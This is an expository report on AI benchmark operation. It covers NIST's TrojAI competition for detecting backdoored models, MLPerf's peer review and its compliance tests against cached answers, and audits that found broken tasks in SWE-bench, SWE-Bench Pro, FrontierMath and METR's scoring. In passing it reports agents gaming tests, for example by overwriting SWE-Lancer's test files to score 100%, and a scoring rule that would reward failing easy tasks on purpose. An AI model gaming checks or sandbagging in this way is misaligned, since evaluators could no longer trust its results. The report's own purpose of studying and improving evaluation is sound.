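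These requirements were meant to make a detector usable after the competition. A detector tuned by hand to one round may be useless on the next type of model if nobody else knows how to tune it. With the configure mode, someone at an agency could retrain it without help from its developers. Containers like those TIRA stores keep a program running as it was, while TrojAI's interface was also supposed to let others adapt the detector. NIST did not expect the early versions to configure themselves reliably.

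The settings file also had to describe the technique, list the changes since the team's previous container and identify the exact version of the source code. An auditor can use this record to see why a score changed between two submissions, provided the team filled it in honestly and kept the code.

Early rounds showed the value of a stable interface. When Round 3 opened, Kulp-McDowall announced that the server had automatically taken all the containers teams were still sharing and run them on the new test models. Round 5 switched from image models to language models, and the interface changed too. TrojAI's *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) told teams that the server would ignore their existing containers and that they had to upload new ones.

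The organisers replaced the rounds' numbers with descriptive names, and TrojAI's *Leaderboard Updates* included a list matching the numbers to the names. The final report still gives what appears to be the same object detection round as July 2022 in its text and August 2022 in its table of datasets.

Stored detectors were useful for checking the leaderboard itself. In the language model round of April 2024, NIST had admitted only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. Researchers on the evaluation side later ran each team's best detector on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The top four detectors had all scored 1 on the official test, but their scores on the new models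 varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

Twelve models are too few to measure how much any one detector's score dropped, and the same kind of check on an earlier question-answering round found no such weakness. But the twelve-model check shows that a perfect score could depend on a choice the operator made when building the test, which no one could have discovered from the published scores alone.

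### The cost of the test material

Each test item on the TrojAI server was a trained AI model, which made the test unusually expensive to build. Reese and colleagues report that the datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and total 3,258.6 gigabytes. The models ranged in size from a few simple layers to 9 billion parameters.

The programme also trained 28,235 models that it left out of the test, about one and a half for every model it included. Some were spares, while others weren't accurate enough or had backdoors that didn't work well enough. NIST released these models as well, but its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that they may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

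The test sets shrank as models grew, from 504 test models in a March 2021 sentiment analysis round to 12 in the April 2024 language model round. With only 12 models, each wrong verdict lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, so a difference of one or two models between competitors means very little. The shortage of fresh test items that would limit other testbeds was therefore at least as severe here, even though the operator could make its own answer key.

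NIST also replaced the server's hardware midway, swapping six graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each for four newer ones with 40 gigabytes each. The number of virtual machines fell too, from six to four. Reese and colleagues mention the change only in passing. If a round stayed open through it, its leaderboard would mix scores from two different testbeds, the same problem that followed the 2025 face recognition upgrade.

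### Did the detectors overfit?

In theory, the TrojAI server was much more exposed to overfitting than NIST's face recognition test. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, compared with every four months for the face recognition test. The answers were yes or no, and the test sets were small. A team that used every opportunity for three months could make about 180 submissions. On 288 hidden models, that is enough for the majority-vote attack to raise the accuracy of random guesses from 50% to about 67%.

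The evaluation team checked whether detectors had memorised particular models (overfitting) or worked only on the kind of model in their own round (over-specialisation).

The overfitting analysis ran the detectors from Round 4, an image classification round of February 2021, on all 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. It scored them by cross-entropy, which penalises a detector more the less probability it gives the correct answer, so lower scores are better. A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the threshold for beating the round was 0.345, about half that.

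One team, led by the contractor Perspecta with Purdue and Rutgers universities, performed poorly on its first submission. Its next three did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets, which suggests that they had memorised the training models. The fifth scored worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and it beat the round's target. A second team improved gradually on the hidden models. A third made many submissions but never came close to the target.

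Detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but they didn't do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. So the detectors overfit to the training models, and repeated submission caused no visible overfitting to the test set. There is also no sign that anyone in the study used the threshold counts to extract answers.

This agrees with the Kaggle results of Roelofs and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker. The study covers one round and graphs three groups of submissions without giving the size of the gaps. On 288 models, a gap of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The teams were researchers under contract who knew that NIST had a holdout set, so they had less reason than a commercial vendor to exploit the test.

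The evaluation team also found that combining several detectors improved scores on the test models, but results on the holdout models varied. Combinations of different teams' detectors beat those from a single team. An operator can discover this only if it has every team's software.

### Tuned to the round

To check for over-specialisation, the evaluation team ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from all three rounds. The detectors could process models from other rounds because all three rounds tested image classifiers.

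Reese and colleagues see progress because some teams' later detectors worked on more rounds than their earlier ones. The Perspecta team's Round 4 detectors, for example, did well on Round 4, and some also did well on Round 2 and passably on Round 3. But by Round 4 the teams had seen the training models from earlier rounds, so good results on those rounds are weak evidence that a detector will work on something new. Earlier detectors' results on later rounds are more informative. Detectors that did well in Round 2 generalised only a little to Rounds 3 and 4 at best, and none of the Round 3 detectors did well on Round 4.

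A holdout set can't reveal this problem, because the operator builds it by the same recipe as the training and test sets. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how well a detector can do by learning the recipe. Without running the model, the detector applies logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, to about 1,000 of the model's weights to decide whether they look like those of a clean or a poisoned model. In most rounds NIST had started all models of one design from the same pre-trained model, and subtracting that model's weights from those of the model being examined made the detector more robust.

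Huster and colleagues report that the method worked remarkably well across many datasets, perhaps partly because backdoors leave a real trace in the weights. But it needs many clean and poisoned examples built the same way as the model under examination, which a buyer of a single suspicious model won't have. The organisers knew about this weakness. They trained models from scratch where they could, because a common starting point made detection significantly easier, and in later rounds they released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned. NIST's *Results* warns that scores apply only to the dataset the detector ran on and don't indicate the detector's general quality.

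### What the operators learned

Reese and colleagues regard the sequestered, containerised evaluation as crucial to the programme because it let them test detectors on kinds of backdoor the teams had never seen. They also report several problems that other operators are likely to face.

The server's metric, cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection. They soon learned to cap their probabilities. Suppose a detector is right about 270 of 288 models. If it gives every verdict a probability of 99.9%, its cross-entropy is about 0.43, too high to meet the round's target of 0.345. If it gives the same verdicts at 90%, it scores about 0.24 and meets the target.

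The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main detection metric. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so both versions of the example would get the same score. But it doesn't give users a probability threshold for rejecting a model. The leaderboard already showed several metrics side by side, which made the change less disruptive for anyone comparing older results.

NIST labelled a model clean if nobody had planted a backdoor in it. But clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. If a detector reported one, the test counted a false alarm even though the weakness was real. The organisers tried to limit this by building accurate and robust models, and teams added filters to remove such alarms. Those filters made the detectors better for users who care only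 about planted backdoors, but for users who care about any exploitable weakness, they only made the detectors better at the test.

In the round on repairing language models, teams had to remove a backdoor while preserving the model's general ability. The score was the share of the backdoor's effect removed multiplied by the share of ability that remained. An entry named after NIST's own example code provided a useful baseline. It came third of seven, ahead of four other entries.

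The leaderboard was open to teams without a contract, but Reese and colleagues write that they involved the research community less than they had wanted, although researchers around the world did use the published datasets. They don't say why, but effort is a plausible reason. Anyone can download a dataset, while a submission requires registration, an institutional contact, a container that follows the interface and slow debugging. The terms of use may also have put off some companies. NIST's *License* allows its staff to use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments, including the design of later rounds, whereas the face recognition agreement limits NIST to the test itself and reruns to correct errors.

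## Consortium rules: how MLCommons lets rivals check each other

NIST can run the TrojAI and face recognition tests itself because the entries fit on its machines. That wouldn't work for MLPerf, the MLCommons consortium's speed tests for AI hardware and software, because the largest systems fill a data centre. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system answers queries with a trained model. Entrants run the tests on their own machines with public data. The entrants, many of whom compete for the same customers, then check each other's work before MLCommons publishes the scores.

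### What entrants share and what they may change

For each test, MLCommons publishes a reference implementation, which is working code for one model and one data set. Entrants may rewrite the code for their own hardware, since identical code would favour the chip it was written for. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page for MLPerf Inference, entrants in the closed division must use the same model as the reference, so that buyers can compare hardware and software directly. Entrants in the open division may use a different model or retrain the original.

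A system can answer faster by calculating less precisely, so the closed division also sets an accuracy target. In the first inference round, in 2019, most entries had to stay within 1% of the reference model's accuracy. The image classifier ResNet-50 gets 76.46% of its test images right, so an entry running it needed at least 75.70%. Entrants could use less precise numbers but couldn't retrain the model or remove parts of it.

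A standard program called the load generator, rather than the entrant, sends the queries and records when the answers arrive. In one scenario, queries come at random moments, as they would from visitors to a website, and the system has to answer 99% of the image queries within a time limit. Its score is the highest query rate at which it meets this requirement.

Checking a 99% claim takes many queries. The original rules allowed a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points (one-twentieth of the remaining 1%) with 99% confidence. That requires 2.576² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0005², or about 263,000 queries, which MLPerf rounded up to 270,336. Slow systems would take hours to answer that many. MLPerf has since added an early-stopping rule, and according to its 2024 *Submission Guidelines*, most scenarios can finish in about ten minutes.

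### A round, week by week

MLPerf's rules for submission and review, in their May 2024 text, provide for about two inference and two training rounds a year. A round goes as follows:

1. At least eight weeks before the deadline, a company registers, signs a licence agreement for its code and starts attending meetings.
2. A week before the deadline, the chair of an inference round gives entrants the random seeds that determine the order of the queries.
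3. On a Friday at 1 p.m. Pacific Time, entrants submit their code, logs and a description of each system. Half an hour later, the chair sends out a summary of the results.
4. In the following week, entrants inspect each other's submissions and file objections.
5. In the second week, they answer the objections, and a review committee decides the disputed ones.
6. In the third week, they hand in corrected code and final results, and have a last chance to withdraw.
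7. On the Wednesday of the fourth week, MLCommons publishes all the results and code at once.

Every entrant has to review at least one other entrant. MLPerf ranks entrants by number of results and pairs those next to each other in the ranking, so the two companies with the most results review each other. This gives a large company a reviewer with similar resources, but it can also pair two newcomers. Every entrant can also read all the code and logs and object to anything in them.

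An objection carries the objector's name and has to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If the committee upholds it and then rejects the company's fix, the company can move the entry to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the competitors' ranking, as long as the company corrects it in later rounds.

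The committee consists of the entrants' representatives and MLCommons officials. It aims for "grudging consensus". If that fails, the entrants vote, with one vote per organisation. An official who hasn't entered anything breaks ties, or a random number generator does if no such official is willing. Two-thirds of the entrants can exclude an entry they consider deceptive.

Companies may vote on objections to their own entries. The rules describe this as relying on a balance of interests instead of avoiding conflicts of interest, which works only if the interests are balanced. A parent company and its subsidiaries share one vote, but a server maker that builds its machines around Nvidia's chips has its own vote and can use it when someone objects to Nvidia's entry.

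The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, and MLCommons later deletes the private copy of the submissions. The committee's decisions don't set precedents, so a lesson from one dispute applies to the next round only if a working group writes it into the rules.

### Checking for stored answers

Competitors can't always tell from the code why a system is fast, particularly if parts of its software are secret. Closed-division entrants must therefore also run compliance tests and submit the logs. One test, TEST04, checks whether a system stores answers and reuses them.

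Storing answers would reduce computation because the load generator draws its queries at random from a limited set, so queries repeat. If a run sends 270,000 queries drawn from 50,000 images, at least 220,000 are repeats, and a system that stored its answers would have to compute fewer than one in five. Real services do store answers to popular queries, but MLPerf bans the practice because how often it helps varies so much between applications.

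In TEST04, the load generator first sends queries that are all different, then sends repeats of the same queries, and the test compares the speeds. A system that takes 10 milliseconds to compute an answer and 1 millisecond to look up a stored one would handle about 100 queries a second in the first part and close to 1,000 in the second. A system that doesn't store answers would run at about the same speed in both.

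The data are public, so a dishonest entrant could compute every answer before the run and still pass the test, because each query would take 1 millisecond in both parts. A store that saves only a small part of the work could also go unnoticed, because the speed-up might be no larger than the normal variation between runs. The entrant also starts the test itself by copying a settings file into the program's folder, so its software could look for that file and behave differently during the test.

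MLPerf's 2025 list required TEST04 for only three of twelve models: ResNet-50, an image generator and a system that detects objects from camera and laser data. None of the language models needed it. According to the same page, the tests ensure only a basic level of compliance, and audits complement them.

Language models have brought other ways to save time. For a test that uses GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) measures accuracy and speed on different data sets, so a company could in principle run a faster, less accurate version for the speed test. TEST07 checks accuracy while the system runs in speed mode. TEST09 requires the average answer length to be within 10% of the reference, because a model that writes shorter answers finishes sooner.

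### Audits

An auditor can look for things that a company's own test run would hide. Under Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in October 2022, the auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and logs in to the company's system remotely. If that isn't possible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. An audit takes at least four hours and can last several days.

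The auditor compares the hardware and software with the company's description, chooses which tests to repeat, and checks that the new scores are within about 2% of the submitted ones. To look for stored answers, the auditor can ask the company to alter the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system without stored answers would then run at a similar speed but give bad answers. If the answers stayed good, they must have come from somewhere other than the altered model. This check covers the main gap in TEST04.

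The company also has to show that its optimisations would work on other models, or on the same model with different settings. This is meant to catch software that is fast only on MLPerf.

The auditor still works on the company's machine and depends partly on the company's staff. The 2022 guidelines allow audits only of systems that customers can already buy or rent, so prototypes are exempt.

### How often the checks find something

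The best public figures come from the first inference round, in 2019. Reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released 166 of the results. Some systems missed the accuracy target or the time limit, others processed too few queries, and some companies misread the rules. The figures don't point to widespread cheating, but they don't separate honest mistakes from deliberate violations.

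Automatic checking scripts found many of the problems, and only about three engineers had to check the submissions by hand. This weakens the case for review by rivals, since a neutral operator could run the same scripts. The test was also new, and its entrants were inexperienced. According to MLCommons' documentation, entrants can now run such a checker themselves before they submit, so the number of simple errors has probably fallen. Outsiders cannot tell, because the committee's work is confidential.

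Any MLCommons member may also object to a result after publication if the entry broke the rules and correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5%. A violation that gives a 4% advantage is therefore open to challenge only before publication. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report. The rules don't specify what happens to the result if the objection succeeds.

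The rules are more explicit about products that aren't on sale yet. A company may enter one as a "preview", but it must submit the finished product in a following round with equal or better performance, or MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. Buyers who rely on NIST's face recognition scores have no comparable protection, since developers may submit prototypes there and never sell them.

### Adding, numbering and retiring tests

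A new test takes about seven months to prepare. Under the 2024 rules, a working group first decides how many tests it can handle, then considers members' proposals to add or drop areas of AI. A task force drafts each new test and an advisory board reviews it. MLCommons wants the board to include people from outside the competing companies. The working group decides whether to accept the test, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. The model is finalized 20 weeks before the deadline and the code four weeks before.

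The rules allow at most two new tests per round, and the normal number is none or one. In April 2026, however, five of the eleven data-centre tests in Inference v6.0 were new or updated (MLCommons, 2026). At least three of them, including the first test of video generation, appear to be entirely new. Either the limit had changed by then or the working group had set it aside.

Members supplied much of the material for that round. Shopify contributed data from its product catalogue, and Meta did engineering work on a test of recommendation systems. Unlike AITE's data providers, these members don't learn any hidden answers by contributing, because every entrant has the same data. Their only advantage is influence over which kind of work the test measures.

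MLCommons retires old tests as it adds new ones. A speech recognition model on the May 2024 list of required compliance tests was missing from the 2025 list, which included four new models. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let companies compare only results from compatible versions of the same test, and MLCommons publishes a table of which versions are compatible. Companies also may not compare an MLPerf result with one from any other test, whereas NIST asks face recognition vendors only to add a disclaimer.

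### Who writes the rules and who can afford to enter

Large vendors have a lot of influence over MLPerf. The co-chairs whom MLCommons quoted in April 2026 came from Dell and AMD. AMD says it has helped define the workloads and rules of the newest test, MLPerf Endpoints, from the start, and according to The Decoder, Nvidia says it is driving that test's definition. Their influence doesn't necessarily bias the rules, because Nvidia and AMD compete and each has reason to resist rules that favour the other. Smaller companies have less protection, since a rule could suit both Nvidia and AMD but leave everyone else worse off.

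Entering probably costs more in staff and machines than in fees, which the submission rules don't mention. An entrant has to attend meetings for at least eight weeks, package its results, review a competitor's code and answer objections within days. Members argued on MLCommons' GitHub pages over how long to accept submissions after the deadline. One side pointed out that first-time entrants may not expect packaging to take up to an hour. The other replied that a longer grace period would encourage everyone to leave things until the last minute. The 2024 rules allow a 60-minute grace period, to be advertised as little as possible, which helps those who have entered before.

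Only MLCommons members and approved "Test Partners" can put their results through the review. Anyone else can run the public tests and publish the scores, but has to label them as unverified.

Complaints about thin participation date back to at least 2022, when HPCwire's *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?* noted that Intel had moved from the closed division to the open one and that IBM promoted its chips for the same kind of work without entering.

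MLCommons has responded with smaller tests. For Training v6.0, MLCommons (2026) introduced one as an entry point for organisations with fewer resources. Its model has 21 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the suite's largest test, and it runs on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Entrants can also choose which tests to run, and inference entries can be quite cheap.

Participation is broad by some measures. Fourteen organisations took part in the first inference round, and MLCommons counted 95 different systems with 13 kinds of accelerator (chips specialised for AI) in Training v6.0. Newcomers to Inference v5.1 included the University of Florida and one individual, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

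Fewer companies compete at the top of the results. Koparkar (2026) wrote on Nvidia's own blog, in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, that in November 2026 Nvidia was the only company whose chips had results on every test in Training v6.1. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the largest systems in that round: 10,240 of Nvidia's chips, 8,192 of Google's and 128 of AMD's. It found only one test that allowed a clean comparison of all three companies' accelerators, with eight of each.

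Because companies can choose which MLPerf tests to enter, small ones can take part, but large ones can also skip a test they expect to lose. NIST's rule of publishing every result prevents this within a track. MLPerf gives no overall score, so at least a company can't get a higher total by entering more tests.

### From rounds to rolling submission

Two rounds a year are too slow for software that changes every few weeks. In March 2026, at Nvidia's GTC conference, MLCommons (2026) announced that MLPerf Endpoints would accept results at any time, starting in the second quarter. The test sends requests to a model through an API, as customers do, so it can also measure commercial cloud services. MLCommons promised to keep peer review and audits.

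Endpoints reports a curve of results at different loads, because a system responds to each user more slowly when it serves many at once. Entrants must measure at least seven points, and MLCommons publishes only those points, without smoothing the curve between them. Its co-founder David Kanter told Nutanix, a software company, that this prevents performance from being misrepresented by 20% to 30%. A company can start with a basic curve and add points as its software improves.

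The cloud company CoreWeave cites an MLCommons-verified Endpoints result of 28 July 2026, so results have appeared outside the old rounds. On its *MLPerf Inference* page, MLCommons still promises results from the older tests about every six months.

MLPerf's data are public, so repeated entries can't gradually reveal them as they would a hidden test, and the scarce resource is reviewers' time. In a round, entrants review each other's results at the same time. Each has a reason to be thorough, because a rival's unfairly high score would be published beside its own on the same day. If a company submits alone in July, its competitors may be busy with other work. The announcement doesn't explain who would review such an entry, and the rule that pairs entrants by number of results wouldn't work without several entering at once.

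Testing through an API also makes it harder to know what is being tested. On the Endpoints *Benchmark Suite Results* page, each point links to a report on the hardware, software and measurements behind it. But for a commercial cloud service, a reviewer would have to trust the company's description or get access to its machines.

### Rivals or a neutral operator

Engineers who have spent months making the same model run faster know which tricks are possible and can recognise them in a rival's code. A government agency would struggle to match that knowledge. Rivals also have a commercial reason to look, and MLCommons doesn't have to pay them. Because entrants use their own machines, MLPerf can test systems with 10,000 accelerators, which NIST could hardly buy just for testing.

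MLPerf is also easier for outsiders to audit than NIST's face recognition tests, whose scores nobody outside NIST can recompute. After publication, anyone with the right hardware can rerun an MLPerf entry in the "available" category, because its software has to be public or on the market.

This openness wouldn't suit every test. Entrants who run a test themselves have to see its questions, which is harmless if the test measures speed but would ruin a test of accuracy. MLCommons holds back some of the prompts in its AI safety test, AILuminate. Developers of face recognition software would probably also refuse to show their code to competitors, and NIST doesn't require them to.

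A neutral operator is also fairer to small companies. NIST tests face recognition entries in the order they arrive and requires only a working program and a signed agreement. An MLPerf entrant needs staff who can defend its own submission and examine someone else's, and most of the votes may belong to companies that sell the same supplier's chips. Deliberations are confidential, so it is hard to check whether such a majority has ever decided a dispute. MLCommons could publish the number of objections in each round, how many the committee upheld and how many entries changed as a result, without revealing anyone's code.

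## Audits of the tests: faulty tasks and corrected scores

MLPerf's reviewers look for faults in the entries, but a test can also be faulty. A wrong answer key or an unfair checking program distorts scores across the leaderboard, often without anyone noticing. Auditors found faults in at least a sixth of the tasks in one well-known test, about 30% in another and 42% in a third.

### Reviews of many benchmarks

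*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 good practices drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two team members examined each benchmark, gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per practice and agreed on a final score. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

Maintenance averaged 9.6. It covers whether the developers check that the code still works, give users a way to report faults and name a contact, all of which take little work compared with building a benchmark. Implementation scored lowest, at 6.2. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers supplied no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and for 14 they reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

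Reuel and colleagues discussed versioning but did not score it, because the right approach depends on the benchmark. They also left out retirement, because nobody can judge it while a benchmark is still in use. Both matter a lot for a standing testbed. They graded the care taken with a benchmark, not whether its answers are right, so a benchmark with full marks could still have a faulty answer key.

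Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did look for wrong results. They took ten popular open-source benchmarks for agents and checked two things: whether an agent can succeed at a task only by having the ability in question, and whether a pass really means that the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws of the one kind, seven had flaws of the other, and all ten had gaps in how their developers reported results. The ten aren't a random sample, and a single flaw was enough to count, so the figures don't mean that most agent benchmarks are useless. But where Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a flaw, it was often large:

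- On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The harness counts an unchanged database as a success. An agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than an agent that used GPT-4o.
- On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that held the tests and score 100% without solving anything.
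- KernelBench checks programs for graphics processors on random inputs that vary in value but never in shape or memory layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, had the opposite problem. Some of its tasks use live websites that changed after the benchmark came out. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser and lowered the leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points. An operator who regularly reran a reference system would have seen its score fall, but not why. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment at release.

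### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to correct an earlier set of programming problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The agent receives only a description of the fault and the project's code, and its solution must pass tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February 2026. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, were faulty:

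- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't mention. For one problem from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". An agent that fixes the fault with a function of any other name fails.
- In 26, the tests covered more than the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but the original developers had fixed three at once and the tests check all three.
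- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole set. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the overall rate is 16.4%. It is probably higher, because when a test accepts wrong solutions, o3 passes it and the problem never reaches the auditors. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect solutions, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

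Because 82 problems are nearly impossible to solve from the description, an honest agent could hardly score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points. On one of them, its reasoning included the required parameter, recalled from Django's release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each of the three reproduced the original solution or details of the description for some problems. Faulty tests therefore favor models that saw the solution during training, since they can reproduce a name the tests require that other models would have to guess from the description.

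OpenAI built this test and sells models that compete on it. Its engineers also chose which problems to check based on its own model's failures, which would have seriously biased the scores if OpenAI had used the findings to correct them. Instead, it stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same and move to a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The problems are public, so anyone can check the faults OpenAI describes.

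### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that advice five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The company had tested the benchmark for contamination in February but did not audit its tasks until later.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). The remaining 445 tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

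This audit also covered tests that are too lenient. Engineers judged leniency to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%. An operator who relies on AI agents alone may therefore miss many of the faults that let wrong answers pass.

In the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is a rough check from outside OpenAI. Excluding tasks flagged for lenient tests, which don't make a task unsolvable, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

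The leading score was also too high to be genuine. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but by OpenAI's counts only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound. At least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, which a model can pass because the tests are lenient, or because it guessed an unstated detail or had seen the solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

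Both benchmarks have the same underlying weakness. Developers write tests to check whether a particular change works, so they have no reason to allow for every other valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is closer to a shared testbed, because nearly all of its problems are secret. Mathematicians wrote several hundred of them for the research organisation Epoch AI, and other experts reviewed each one. At launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

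In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would follow a human review. According to the dated change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The true error rate was therefore 42%, about eight times the rate given earlier in this section. The new version has 338 problems, and the old one remains available.

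Epoch doesn't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Perhaps human reviewers checked whether a solution looked right, whereas by 2026 the best models could solve many of the problems themselves, so disagreements with the answer key were easier to notice. One round of expert review is weak evidence that a hard answer key is correct, so AITE, where experts also confirm hidden answers before a test opens, could have the same problem.

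Scores rose across the board after the repair, while the ranking of the models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version therefore seems to have been more reliable for comparing models than for judging how good they were at mathematics. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the new version. If every error had caused the old version to reject the right answer, a model that good would have scored only about 50% on it.

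Epoch audited its own test, which OpenAI had funded. Neither stood to gain much from publishing a 42% fault rate, so the count is unlikely to be inflated. But keeping the problems secret made the errors harder to find. Epoch had offered rewards for reporting errors since 2024, and 147 problems were still faulty two years later. The LessWrong user, by contrast, could go through SWE-Bench Pro without anyone's permission.

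### METR's time horizons

Scores can also be wrong even when every task is sound. METR, a non-profit research organisation, reports a time horizon for each AI model, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives the model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the passes and failures. It assumes that the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

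METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake in the fitting program. The program penalised large values of β, the steepness of each curve, so all the curves were slightly too flat. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, odds of 4 to 1, its horizon is 4^(1/β) hours. Lowering β from 0.60 to 0.55 raises that horizon from 10.1 to 12.4 hours with no change in the model.

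METR fixed the program on 3 March 2026, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to understate weak models and overstate strong ones, so it had also exaggerated progress. METR didn't have to rerun any models, because the fit uses only the recorded passes and failures.

A 20% error is small next to the other uncertainties. METR's margins of error often run from half the estimate to double it, mainly because of which tasks happen to be in the set. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Without the public tasks, which make up 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because it had done especially well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

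METR also altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The real record included a few failures on very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. In a competition, a scoring rule like this would let a developer gain by failing easy tasks on purpose. Any operator could detect the problem before opening a leaderboard by turning some failures into passes and checking that no score drops.

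METR does a lot to let outsiders check its scoring. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page links to the analysis code and raw results, although most of the tasks are private, and at least one outsider has refitted the data with a different curve. Publishing this material is safer for METR than it would be for a testbed with open entry, because METR decides which models to test. Developers who can submit repeatedly could use task-by-task results to adapt to the test, as in Allouah and Duchi's attack.

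### Choices after finding a fault

An operator who finds a faulty task has four main options:

1. Correct the checking program and rescore every system's saved answers.
2. Correct the task itself, start a new version of the test and run the systems again.
3. Drop the task and recalculate everyone's score without it.
4. Retire the test.

A flawed task can often be repaired in more than one way. For the SymPy problem, the operator could delete the tests for the two faults that the description leaves out. The agents' saved solutions would still be valid and would only need rescoring. Or the operator could add the two faults to the description, which would make the task harder and perhaps better, but every system would have to attempt it again. If a testbed's older entries may no longer run, it is usually better to leave the description unchanged, even if the task becomes a little easier.

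Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the checking program rejects correct answers on 10 of them. Developer A's system solves 72 of the other 90 tasks and developer B's solves 74. On the 10 faulty tasks, A's system gives 9 correct answers and B's gives 4, but the program rejects all of them.

| What the operator does | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 of 100 | 74 of 100 | B |
| Drops the 10 broken tasks | 72 of 90 (80%) | 74 of 90 (82%) | B |
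| Repairs all 10 and rescores the saved answers | 81 of 100 | 78 of 100 | A |
| Repairs only the 4 that B's system solved | 75 or 76 of 100 | 78 of 100 | B |

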